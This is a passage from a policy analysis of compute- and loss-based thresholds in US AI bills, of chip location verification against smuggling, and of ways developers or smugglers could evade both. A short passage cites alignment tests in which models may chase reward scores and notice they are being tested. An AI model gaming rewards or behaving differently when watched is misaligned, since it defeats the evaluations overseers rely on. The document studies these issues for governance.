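| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text about equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI had used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train it to reason. GPT-4.5 predicted text best, with the lowest loss of the four models, but scored below both o1 and o3, so a legal limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

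Pretraining compute would have been similarly misleading. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept increasing compute as it had for earlier versions, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. US laws that also count reinforcement learning avoid some of this error, but they count every operation equally, regardless of how much it adds to a model's abilities.

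Pachocki proposed that companies slow themselves down by each promising not to go below a certain loss until it could monitor and understand its models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in training methods, so better algorithms don't make a loss limit obsolete. A developer can also measure loss before the reinforcement learning that might make a model dangerous.

Besides the missing effect of reinforcement learning, Kaplan objects that a developer could make its loss look worse with little effect on sales, for example by changing how training ends, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. A limit might also push companies toward smaller models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, its small Haiku 5.5 model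 scored 3.19, while Fable 5.2, which has the largest base model of the four it compared, scored lower, at 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and he is right to, since Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested.

Writing a loss threshold into a statute would be difficult anyway. OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures are on different scales, so Congress would have to choose a common set of text for measuring loss, and developers could not be allowed to train on it.

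### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, raised the main objection to compute thresholds in July 2024, before these disclosures. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds ignored many techniques that make a model much better without adding to its training compute. She emphasized the computation done when a model is used, which she thought could greatly increase its risk.

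*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024. Hooker was therefore predicting how the threshold would perform before any known model had crossed it. Within two months of her prediction, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which supported what she had said about computation at the time of use.

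Pistillo and Villalobos take such objections seriously but think better drafting can resolve them. They examine four techniques that could let a developer keep a model's abilities while staying under a threshold, and propose a remedy for each. They wrote about the 2023 executive order, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, and the last column below applies their analysis to later laws.

| Technique | Saving in training compute | Proposed remedy | SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act |
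|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | None, but it splits the total | Count it above 15% of the original run | Count all of it |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if its teacher is covered, or lower the threshold tenfold | Leave out the teacher's compute |
| Enlarging an existing model | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25 | Probably count both stages, with no adjustment for the saving |
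| More computation per answer | About 100 times | Convert the extra into training compute | Leave it out |

### Fine-tuning and enlarged models

The 2023 order didn't clearly say whether fine-tuning counted toward training compute, which could have created a loophole. A developer might have trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then added 5 × 10^25 of "fine-tuning" and reported neither. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to catch this kind of disguised retraining without affecting the tens of thousands of people who make small changes to public models.

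Their 15% comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues on a DeepMind model called Chinchilla. Loss in those experiments varied by about 1% at random, so an improvement of 2% is large enough to be real. With the exponent of 0.15 that they take from the paper, a 2% improvement requires:

0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

The improvement takes 14.4% more compute, which is rounded up. This result depends heavily on the exponent. With a value of 0.05, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the same improvement would take about 50% more compute. A fixed percentage also gives developers a reason to stop fine-tuning at 14%. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid both problems by counting all the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning.

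Compute thresholds are still weak at covering companies that build on someone else's model. The legal publication Lawfare warns that if SB 53 doesn't count the original developer's compute, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune a downloadable near-frontier model and have few legal duties.

A developer can enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and then continuing to train it. In one comparison, models enlarged this way needed about half as much compute to match models trained from scratch, and training the small starting model took 1% of the total. A developer could in principle use 6 × 10^25 operations to match the performance of a 1.2 × 10^26 run. Halving a 10^26 threshold for enlarged models would cover this model, but the same adjustment would be wrong for other methods, which save between 20% and 76% of the compute.

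In a related technique called merging, a developer combines the parameters of several trained models with little or no further training. If two models each took 7 × 10^25 operations to train, their combined training compute is 1.4 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 refers to "the original training run" in the singular, so lawyers could argue about whether the second model's compute counts toward the merged model's total.

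### Learning from larger models

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of another model (the teacher), often using much less compute than the teacher did. Orca, a small model that Microsoft researchers trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe reinforcement learning techniques in which a trained system helps a new one learn. One student needed only about a tenth of the steps to match a system trained from scratch, and then outperformed it.

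Most of their examples are small by today's standards, and some of the savings were smaller. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute, which would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^25 for such models rather than the 10^25 they suggest.

Their other remedy, covering a student model whenever its teacher is covered, doesn't require estimating the saving. It addresses what they call an "incognito" teacher, a large model that a company trains, never releases, and uses to produce a smaller one for sale. Under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, training the teacher would make the company a frontier developer, but the student it sells might not be a frontier model.

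A rule covering every model distilled from a covered frontier model would be too broad. With no lower size limit, it would apply even to an email-sorting model with a few million parameters. Lawmakers could limit the rule to distilled models that come close to the original on tests of dangerous capabilities. It would still miss models distilled from a foreign model that no US law covers, unless it counted the foreign model's compute too.

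Distillation may also affect how to read Kaplan's disclosure. Nesov speculates that one of the later Opus 4 models learned partly from a version of Mythos. If so, its own training total understates the compute that went into its abilities, and a company without a model like Mythos would have needed more compute to build it. That would make a law covering the teacher model's developer more effective, but a competitor able to buy the teacher's answers might still build a similar model with as little compute.

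Artificial training data raises the same issue. A company might spend 4 × 10^25 operations generating text and 8 × 10^25 training a model on it. The European Commission would count both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, while the FRONTIER Act would apparently count only the 8 × 10^25.

### Computation at the time of use

A model can also perform better by using more compute on each request, either to reason at length or to write many answers and choose the best. In one experiment on mathematics problems, making ten times as many attempts improved results about as much as using five times the training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and given ten attempts would roughly match a model trained with 10^26 operations and given one attempt.

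Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. After that, most abilities stop improving, though mathematics and programming can gain more. They propose adding the equivalent amount to a model's training total. A model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 per request, so if its developer raised that to 10^14, the law would treat it as a 10^26 model. (Their own worked example raises it to 10^15 but still calls this a thousandfold increase.)

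This remedy is the least practical of the four. Training compute is fixed when training ends, but whoever runs a model, possibly a stranger who downloaded it, can decide how long it works on each request. The same model would therefore be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. The conversion also varies by task.

If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses a thousand times as much computation costs $10. Cost may therefore limit the problem for free chatbots, since a company can't afford to spend that much on every customer, but $10 would hardly matter to someone who needs one working cyberattack. It would be better for safety tests to give a model as much computation as a determined attacker could buy. Some duties in the bills could require this without changing who is covered.

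### How rough can the filter be?

If compute is only an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, then when a model like GPT-4.5 turns out weaker than expected, its developer only has to file a report and do some testing. The filter can therefore flag quite a few weaker models by mistake without placing much burden on developers.

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a threshold that was right at the start would be six times too high after one year and 36 times too high after two. This also weakens supporters' argument that avoiding the law means building a worse model, because a developer who waits a few months for better methods can stay below the threshold and lose little.

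Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, according to 机器之心. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate, or nearly nine years at 30% a year. Given that range, no legislature can know how long a number chosen now will last, so it matters who can change it later. A lower threshold would cover more of the models that Kaplan described, except perhaps those that used "considerably less". But a run at that level costs about $14 million, so the threshold would also begin to include developers well behind the frontier.

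### Whether the largest runs get there first

Even if capabilities come to require less training compute, supporters can argue that they appear first in the largest models, which the law covers. Anthropic's latest releases partly support this. Among the four models it compared in its alignment tests, those with larger base models were stronger, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 179.4 on the company's capability scale, against 177.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's best unreleased model in November scored 186.3. Kaplan's statement doesn't put any of these three models below 10^26 operations.

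However, his statement includes models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations of training compute, and models with less pretraining outperformed GPT-4.5. So the largest training run usually produces the most capable model within one company at a given time, but less reliably across companies or when training methods change.

The head start may also be short. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for that capability falls below 10^26 operations in a little over seven months. Nesov reaches a similar result from different guesses: if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the newest methods are three times as efficient, another developer could now match it with 10^26.

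The delay before a new capability appears in models trained with less compute still has some value. If a threshold covers the first model with that capability, and the law gives officials the test results, they would know what to test for before the models that need less compute arrive. They would then need another way to find those later models.

### Compute for research

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use it to test ideas, produce training data and run reinforcement learning, so a company with very little of it is unlikely to find methods that reduce the compute needed for training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models (2025)* qualifies this by distinguishing innovations that took many operations to develop, because researchers had to train large models, from those that took few operations but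 needed many chips at once.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to measure the contribution. METR had attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli uses a simple model of progress:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%. He argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute for its researchers once AI made them more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an assumption about how much Anthropic expanded its research compute. The basic point is plausible, because researchers with more ideas need more chips to test them.

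But this argument supports monitoring a company's total computing power, while the bills set their thresholds for a single model. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. A training run just under the threshold would use less than 8% of that. The company could use the rest for experiments without any of its models counting as a frontier model.

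Some proposals already focus on research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies could still use the rest for safety work and other purposes. The paper's definition of "capabilities activities" deliberately includes some harmless work so that companies can't avoid the limit by renaming projects. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a milder proposal, that companies publish how they divide their compute.

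Either idea would remain useful despite improvements in algorithmic efficiency for longer than a threshold of 10^26 operations per model, but both would be harder to enforce. A developer can add up the operations in one training run from its own logs, but an official checking a company's research budget would need to know how many chips the company has and what each one is doing.

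## Can chips be monitored reliably, and at what cost?

To limit a company's research compute, officials would have to know where its chips are and how they are being used. Location is much easier to check, because no signal travels faster than light. Many supporters of the Chip Security Act favor a location check that relies on this limit.

### Timing a signed reply

GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which the company wrote with an advocacy group, the American Security Fund, explains the method. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it has an interest in the bill, but the physics it describes is sound. A check has four steps:

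1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key held in a protected part of its hardware, and replies.
3. The server verifies the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

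Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, and the signal has to go both ways:

greatest distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Each extra millisecond raises that limit by 100 km.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds from a chip whose owner says it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The reply time shows that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server, but it can't confirm the owner's claim, because that range also covers much of Malaysia and a good part of Indonesia. A reply over fiber from Shenzhen, in southern China, would take at least 26 milliseconds, because the city is about 2,600 km from Singapore. The 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, which is usually enough for export enforcement.

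A cautious official would allow for faster links. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second. At that speed, the 10-millisecond limit corresponds to a maximum distance of 1,500 km, and Shenzhen is still well outside that range.

Real networks are slower than this because cables go around mountains and undersea obstacles, congestion holds up data, and equipment inside the data center adds delay. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is. The server can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply, which removes much of the delay from congestion. Using several servers narrows down the location, because each one gives a circle that must contain the chip, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The servers also time signals to one another to detect tampering with any of them.

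The method works less well close to China. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a server on Taiwan's west coast might need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip is not on the mainland. Delays from ordinary network equipment could take up much of that time. Malaysia and Singapore, the focus of much of the concern about smuggling, are far enough away for the check to be useful.

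### Relays, stolen keys and silence

A smuggler might try to fool the server by having a computer in Kuala Lumpur answer for a chip in Shenzhen. That computer can't sign the challenge because it doesn't have the chip's key, and the smuggler can't prepare the answer in advance because the challenge is new each time. The computer has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature before replying. The whole trip takes at least 28 milliseconds over fiber, slightly longer than a direct answer from the chip. A relay can only add delay, which makes the chip look farther away.

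This protection depends on the key staying inside the chip. With a copy of the key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign challenges itself and answer within a few milliseconds while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. Smugglers have that access. If each chip has its own key, they would have to extract each one separately, but spending even $1,000 per extraction might still be worthwhile for a $25,000 chip.

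Tee and Happel instead propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which nobody can copy out of memory. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A national system would need to be very accurate on a much larger scale. If it checked a million chips every week and wrongly rejected one in a thousand, officials would get 1,000 false alarms a week.

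The easiest way to evade location checks is to let the chip stop responding. Officials can't accept a missing response as a valid location, but it doesn't prove smuggling either, because chips also break, sit in warehouses and go offline for repairs. If 2% of a million chips were unresponsive at any time, officials would have 20,000 to explain. They could reasonably ignore a few scattered failures and investigate when 500 chips at one address stop responding in the same week.

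Some data centers are cut off from outside networks for security, so their chips cannot respond to remote checks. For these, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to on-site audits.

### Inspectors, statements and internet addresses

An inspector can see who runs a building and whether the chips are there, which no signal can show. The inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. If a tenth of the chips at a large site are missing, a random sample of 30 serial numbers has a 96% chance of including at least one:

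1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the owner can't prepare, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Requiring each sampled chip to sign a challenge would at least expose chips borrowed to replace missing ones, because their keys would not match those of the originals. To pass, the owner would have to bring the originals back.

Surprise inspections don't help if the chips are moved after the visit. GeoComply cites a December 2025 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that the Chinese company DeepSeek used thousands of banned Nvidia chips that had first been installed in data centers in other countries. According to that report, the chips passed inspection by server companies before the installations were dismantled and shipped to China. If that is accurate, the inspectors may have done their job properly.

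The other methods cost less but give weaker evidence:

| Method | What it shows | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Signed ping | The holder of the key is within a certain distance | Extract the key |
| Site inspection | The chips are there that day | Move them later |
| Company statement | The company says it has the chips | Lie, or overlook a theft |
| Internet address | Traffic passes through a certain network | Route it through a rented server |
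| GPS | A receiver picks up certain satellite signals | Imitate the signals |

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls. A company's statement is more credible when the company has a lot to lose by lying. A large American cloud provider that lies risks prosecution and the loss of its export privileges, while a shell company can close to avoid those consequences.

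Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighboring systems regularly confirm that they can still reach one another. These checks don't reveal where the systems are, but they would detect the theft of a few machines because the connections would break. They might not detect a smuggler moving the whole data center, and the DeepSeek report describes something similar.

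### CSET's comparison

The most thorough comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They judged whether each method's results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team had reviewed five categories: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only in-person inspections and ping checks met all four standards. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

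The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips physical inspections and ping checks would each detect per dollar. Inspections never detected more per dollar than ping checks. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but because it held in every scenario, it is unlikely to depend on one doubtful number.

The result is plausible because the two methods' costs grow differently. If an overseas inspection costs $20,000, that is $2 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips but $400 per chip at an office with 50, and inspections have to be repeated. Most of the cost of a ping system is for setup and running the servers, so checking another chip costs very little. CSET also expects ping checks to scale better as companies deploy more chips. It would keep inspectors for following up leads, which seems right, since a ping can show that something is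 wrong but not who did it.

CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had earlier given a lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a software-only scheme and maintain it for several years. The estimates cover somewhat different systems, because CSET's proposal also needs inspectors and an outside operator for the servers. Even if the full system cost $100 million, 100 times the IAPS figure, that would be $100 per chip for a million chips, or 0.4% of a $25,000 price.

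CSET recommends the following arrangement if Congress goes ahead:

- At first, each company chooses its own method, so that the industry can develop and test several.
- After a trial period, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires the best method or keeps the choice open.
- One body is responsible throughout for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it isn't there.
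- A third party certified by the bureau runs the servers.

The third recommendation addresses a weakness in ordinary export checks. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it could be diverted at each sale. If each company has to report only on its own customer, a chip can disappear between two of them even if they all report truthfully. With an outside operator, Nvidia also would not be running the checks on its own customers.

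CSET expects the system to give investigators leads and to raise smugglers' costs by forcing them to extract keys or set up decoy sites. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. The report also argues that the method's limitations are serious and have had too little attention. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues for accepting an imperfect system, because even an unreliable early warning lets the bureau act sooner and raises smugglers' risk of getting caught. That is reasonable as long as the bureau has people to follow up the warnings, but GeoComply calls it chronically understaffed.

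China could still get some chips even if the checks worked perfectly. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats an allegation that Huawei used front companies to buy more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Chips made to Huawei's own designs would not respond to checks from an American server.

### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained about the tracking requirements in March 2026. Joseph Hoefer had already argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that tracking was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good.

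Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, disagrees. He told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. According to Newsroom America's summary of his November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, particularly because it concerns a bill he sponsored.

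Nvidia provided better evidence two weeks later, on November 30, when it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data center chips and that customers could use it to verify their chips' identity and location for government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays. Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips by a similar method to guard against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

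These examples make it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, though it is still partly fair to call them untested. Alphabet's checks cover machines in its own buildings, where nobody in charge wants them to fail. Fleet Intelligence began as an opt-in service that customers install themselves to monitor the health of their chips, so customers planning to smuggle chips probably did not volunteer. Its reporting program runs on the customer's machines, and a dishonest customer could try to remove it. A national system would have to work against people who own the hardware and are paid to defeat it.

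Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes the need for something better. At the Senate hearing on December 3, he said he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

How soon monitoring could begin depends mostly on the method. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia could add ping checks with a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that companies or officials could introduce in about a year, which matches the deadline in the 2026 drafts of the bill. Hardware that resists key extraction would take longer, because designers would have to build it into a new generation of chips.

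### Could tracking make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, argues that manufacturers would sell the same chips to American agencies, hospitals and allied armed forces, so a flaw in the tracking system could reveal where those chips are. An attacker might also use the system to break in and disable the chips. Older chips could keep the same flaws long after newer designs had removed them.

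One objection to the 2025 bill was that the study of stronger measures would lead to a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the bill states only that it does not require them.

Even so, a ping check is very different from a kill switch, which must accept an outside command that changes what the chip does. A ping check only requires the chip to reply to a random number, so a well-designed one gives the server no access to the chip's data and no way to stop it. It also takes very little extra computation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that tracking would need more components and power and would slow chips down, but that concern applies much more to new hardware than to software that occasionally signs a short message.

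The risk of location data being stolen is harder to dismiss. A ping gives only a rough distance, but the system also has to store each chip's intended address. A list of every advanced chip outside the United States would be worth stealing, and CSET's certified operator would have to protect it. Officials could reduce the damage from a breach by leaving military sites out of the network and inspecting them in person.

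As a warning, the center cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in it. He showed that users could forge the data field the government relied on, and so keep their encryption while shutting the police out. The center instead says the flaw allowed unauthorized access. Blaze's finding is more relevant to chip tracking, because a flaw is at least as likely to let smugglers escape the system as to let hackers into it.

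### Measuring what a cluster does

To find out whether a company had used 10^26 operations to train one model, an official would need to know how many chips it used, how much work each chip did, and which work belonged to that training run. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips and how much work they did from power use. For example, the 29,000 H100s that could finish such a run in 100 days would draw about 41 megawatts. But outsiders can't tell from power use alone whether the chips were training a model, because the same cluster could draw about as much power answering customers' questions.

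Software such as Fleet Intelligence already shows operators how heavily they are using their chips, along with power, temperature and errors. To rely on such records, the government would need to know that nobody had edited them. One proposal is secure logging, in which each chip counts its operations and signs the total with its key. Each log entry would include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone deleted a week of entries, the codes would no longer match. The log would still leave out chips the owner hadn't declared, and a total for each chip wouldn't show how the company divided the work among models.

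Workload classification means trying to infer what type of work a chip is doing from patterns in its activity. In ordinary training, thousands of chips finish a step at about the same time, exchange their results and start again, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall in a regular rhythm. When chips answer customers' requests, the load follows demand. In 2022, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published labeled records from one of the university's computing clusters so that others could train programs to recognize different jobs. Their aim was to run the cluster more efficiently, and its users had no reason to disguise their work.

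A developer hiding a large run could add pauses or mix several jobs together, though this would slow the run somewhat. Reinforcement learning is hard to detect even when the developer isn't hiding it. The model spends much of its time writing answers, which looks like serving customers, and the developer then uses those answers to update the model's parameters. A classifier that looked only for the pattern of chip activity typical of pretraining would miss it.

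The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit made a more exact proposal in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model parameters in their memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, check that they matched the record, and rerun short pieces of the training to confirm that the record was genuine.

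Sampling makes this more practical than it sounds, because a large run involves so many chips. If 29,000 of the million chips in a country took part in an undeclared run, a random sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − (1 − 0.029)^100 ≈ 0.95

Shavit and two colleagues later tested ways of verifying training records on small language models, and these detected a range of attempted forgeries. The full system, with trusted fingerprints on every chip, remained a proposal. One difficulty is that large training runs are not exactly repeatable, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small mismatches, which a forger can try to exploit. The records also contain the company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would probably have to work on the company's premises and take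 away only the result.

On this evidence, the secretary of energy could describe a sensible research program in the time S. 2938 allows for a monitoring plan, but developing a system that works even when a developer is determined to evade it would take longer.

### Limits built into the chip

Some researchers propose that chips enforce a limit on their use instead of only reporting it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes two such mechanisms from a January 2024 report by RAND, a research institute. One is offline licensing, which would let a chip do only a certain amount of processing before its owner had to renew its license. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 10^21 operations in a month. If each license covered that much, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 96,000 licenses, and the issuer would see the total growing before the run reached that size.

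The other mechanism, a "fixed set", would limit which chips, or how many, can communicate with one another. A university could use small groups of chips freely, but nobody could join thousands of them into a training cluster without permission. The Center for a New American Security published a similar proposal for on-chip controls in the same month.

Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with the license verified before the chip can connect.

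The security objection is much stronger against expiring licenses, because a chip stops working when its license runs out. If hackers took the licensing system offline for longer than the licenses lasted, chips in hospitals and power companies would stop along with smuggled ones. Longer licenses reduce that danger, but they also let smuggled chips run for longer. A license based on the number of operations applies equally to a harmless weather model and a dangerous AI system, so the issuer would still have to ask what the work was for.

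### Training spread over many sites

A company can avoid a reporting duty that applies to each facility without tampering with any chip. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each would have as much computing power as one data center at the reporting threshold in S. 5616, but none of their owners would have to report. If the distance between the sites slowed them by a fifth, they would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 36 days instead of 29.

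How much distance between sites slows training depends on how often they exchange results. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, sending one full set of updates takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips are idle nearly all the time. If the sites exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the chips are idle for 160 seconds for every 5,000 seconds of training, or about 3% of the time.

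Training a model across several sites works, at least at a modest scale. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that their method, DiLoCo, matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, on models of up to 400 million parameters. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, some 1,700 times fewer than the usual threshold. But a large company with private fiber between its buildings has a much easier task than a start-up connecting computers over the public internet. Google had already trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers in 2023.

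Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites, because a remote site can generate answers for hours and needs only an occasional new copy of the model.

Legislators could lower the reporting threshold. The table shows how many sites a developer would need to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days while staying just under different thresholds, assuming 40% utilization and the same loss of a fifth.

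| Reporting line per site | Cost of the chips at that line | Unreported sites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | $2.5 billion | 1 |
| 10,000 H100s | $250 million | 4 |
| 1,000 H100s | $25 million | 37 |
| 100 H100s | $2.5 million | About 370 |

A threshold of 1,000 chips would make evasion difficult, since few companies could run 37 sites unnoticed. It would also cover many chip owners who could never train a frontier model alone.

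A more direct approach is to count all the chips that one company owns, rents or controls, wherever they are. The ten sites would then count as one cluster of 100,000 chips. The company would have to declare its smaller sites, and officials would need a way to detect any it left out. The obvious way is to check sales records, because the 36,000 chips needed for a 100-day run cost about $900 million however many buildings they are in. If a developer rents its chips, officials would need the cloud companies' customer records instead.

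## Who is caught, who is missed and who may move the line

Sales records and customer lists can show officials how much computing power a developer has. The developer owes safety duties only if it also fits the definition in a particular law, and in unusual cases that depends on small details of wording. Five invented developers bring out the differences between California's SB 53 and four federal bills:

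- A large company released a model last year that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It earns $20 billion a year, $2 billion of it from this model, and has spent $40 billion on AI in three years.
- A start-up with $3 billion from investors trained an equally large model. It has no revenue and so far uses the model only for its own research.
- A laboratory trained one of the best models in the world with 5 × 10^25 operations. It has never done a larger run, and it earns $1 billion a year from the model.
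- A foreign developer with no American office used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that anyone can download. It earns $300 million a year and has spent $600 million on AI in three years.
- An American university fine-tunes the foreign model to read old medical records. This takes 10^21 operations, which cost about $1,400 at $2 per chip-hour.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | S. 5616 | S. 2938 |
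|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Covered, top tier | Covered, top tier | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up | Covered, lower tier | Covered, lowest tier | Not covered | Probably not before release | Covered |
| Laboratory | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered at $2 per chip-hour | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign developer | Covered, lower tier | Covered, lowest tier | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
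| University | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Exempt | Covered | Unclear |

### The start-up and the university

The start-up's model may be as dangerous as the large company's, but the start-up's duties vary widely from one measure to another. If thieves copied the model's parameters, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) would require a report only if the theft resulted in death or injury, and would allow 15 days. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours whatever the consequences. S. 2938 would make the start-up take part in government testing. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose no duties on it, because it has no revenue. S. 5616 might not apply until the model has users, although an official could decide that the start-up's own researchers already count as users.

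The university, by contrast, would fall under S. 5616, because the bill defines a developer as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model, with no minimum amount of work. The university would have to run a federal evaluation for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks before sharing the result of a $1,400 project.

S. 2938 applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system but doesn't define "substantially". It also applies to anyone who "owns" one, which might include the holder of a downloaded copy. If the university is covered, the Energy Department could ask it for the original model's training data, which the university has never seen. The minimum fine for one day of violation is about 700 times what the project cost.

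SB 53 probably does not cover the university, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, however, Curl (2025) suggests that a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may also have to count the original developer's compute, in which case Airbnb could become a frontier developer by adapting the Chinese model Qwen for customer service. This reading relies on the definition of a frontier *model*, which adds up the compute used across the stages of training. The definition of a frontier *developer* supports counting only the company's own compute, though a court could still find the two definitions hard to reconcile.

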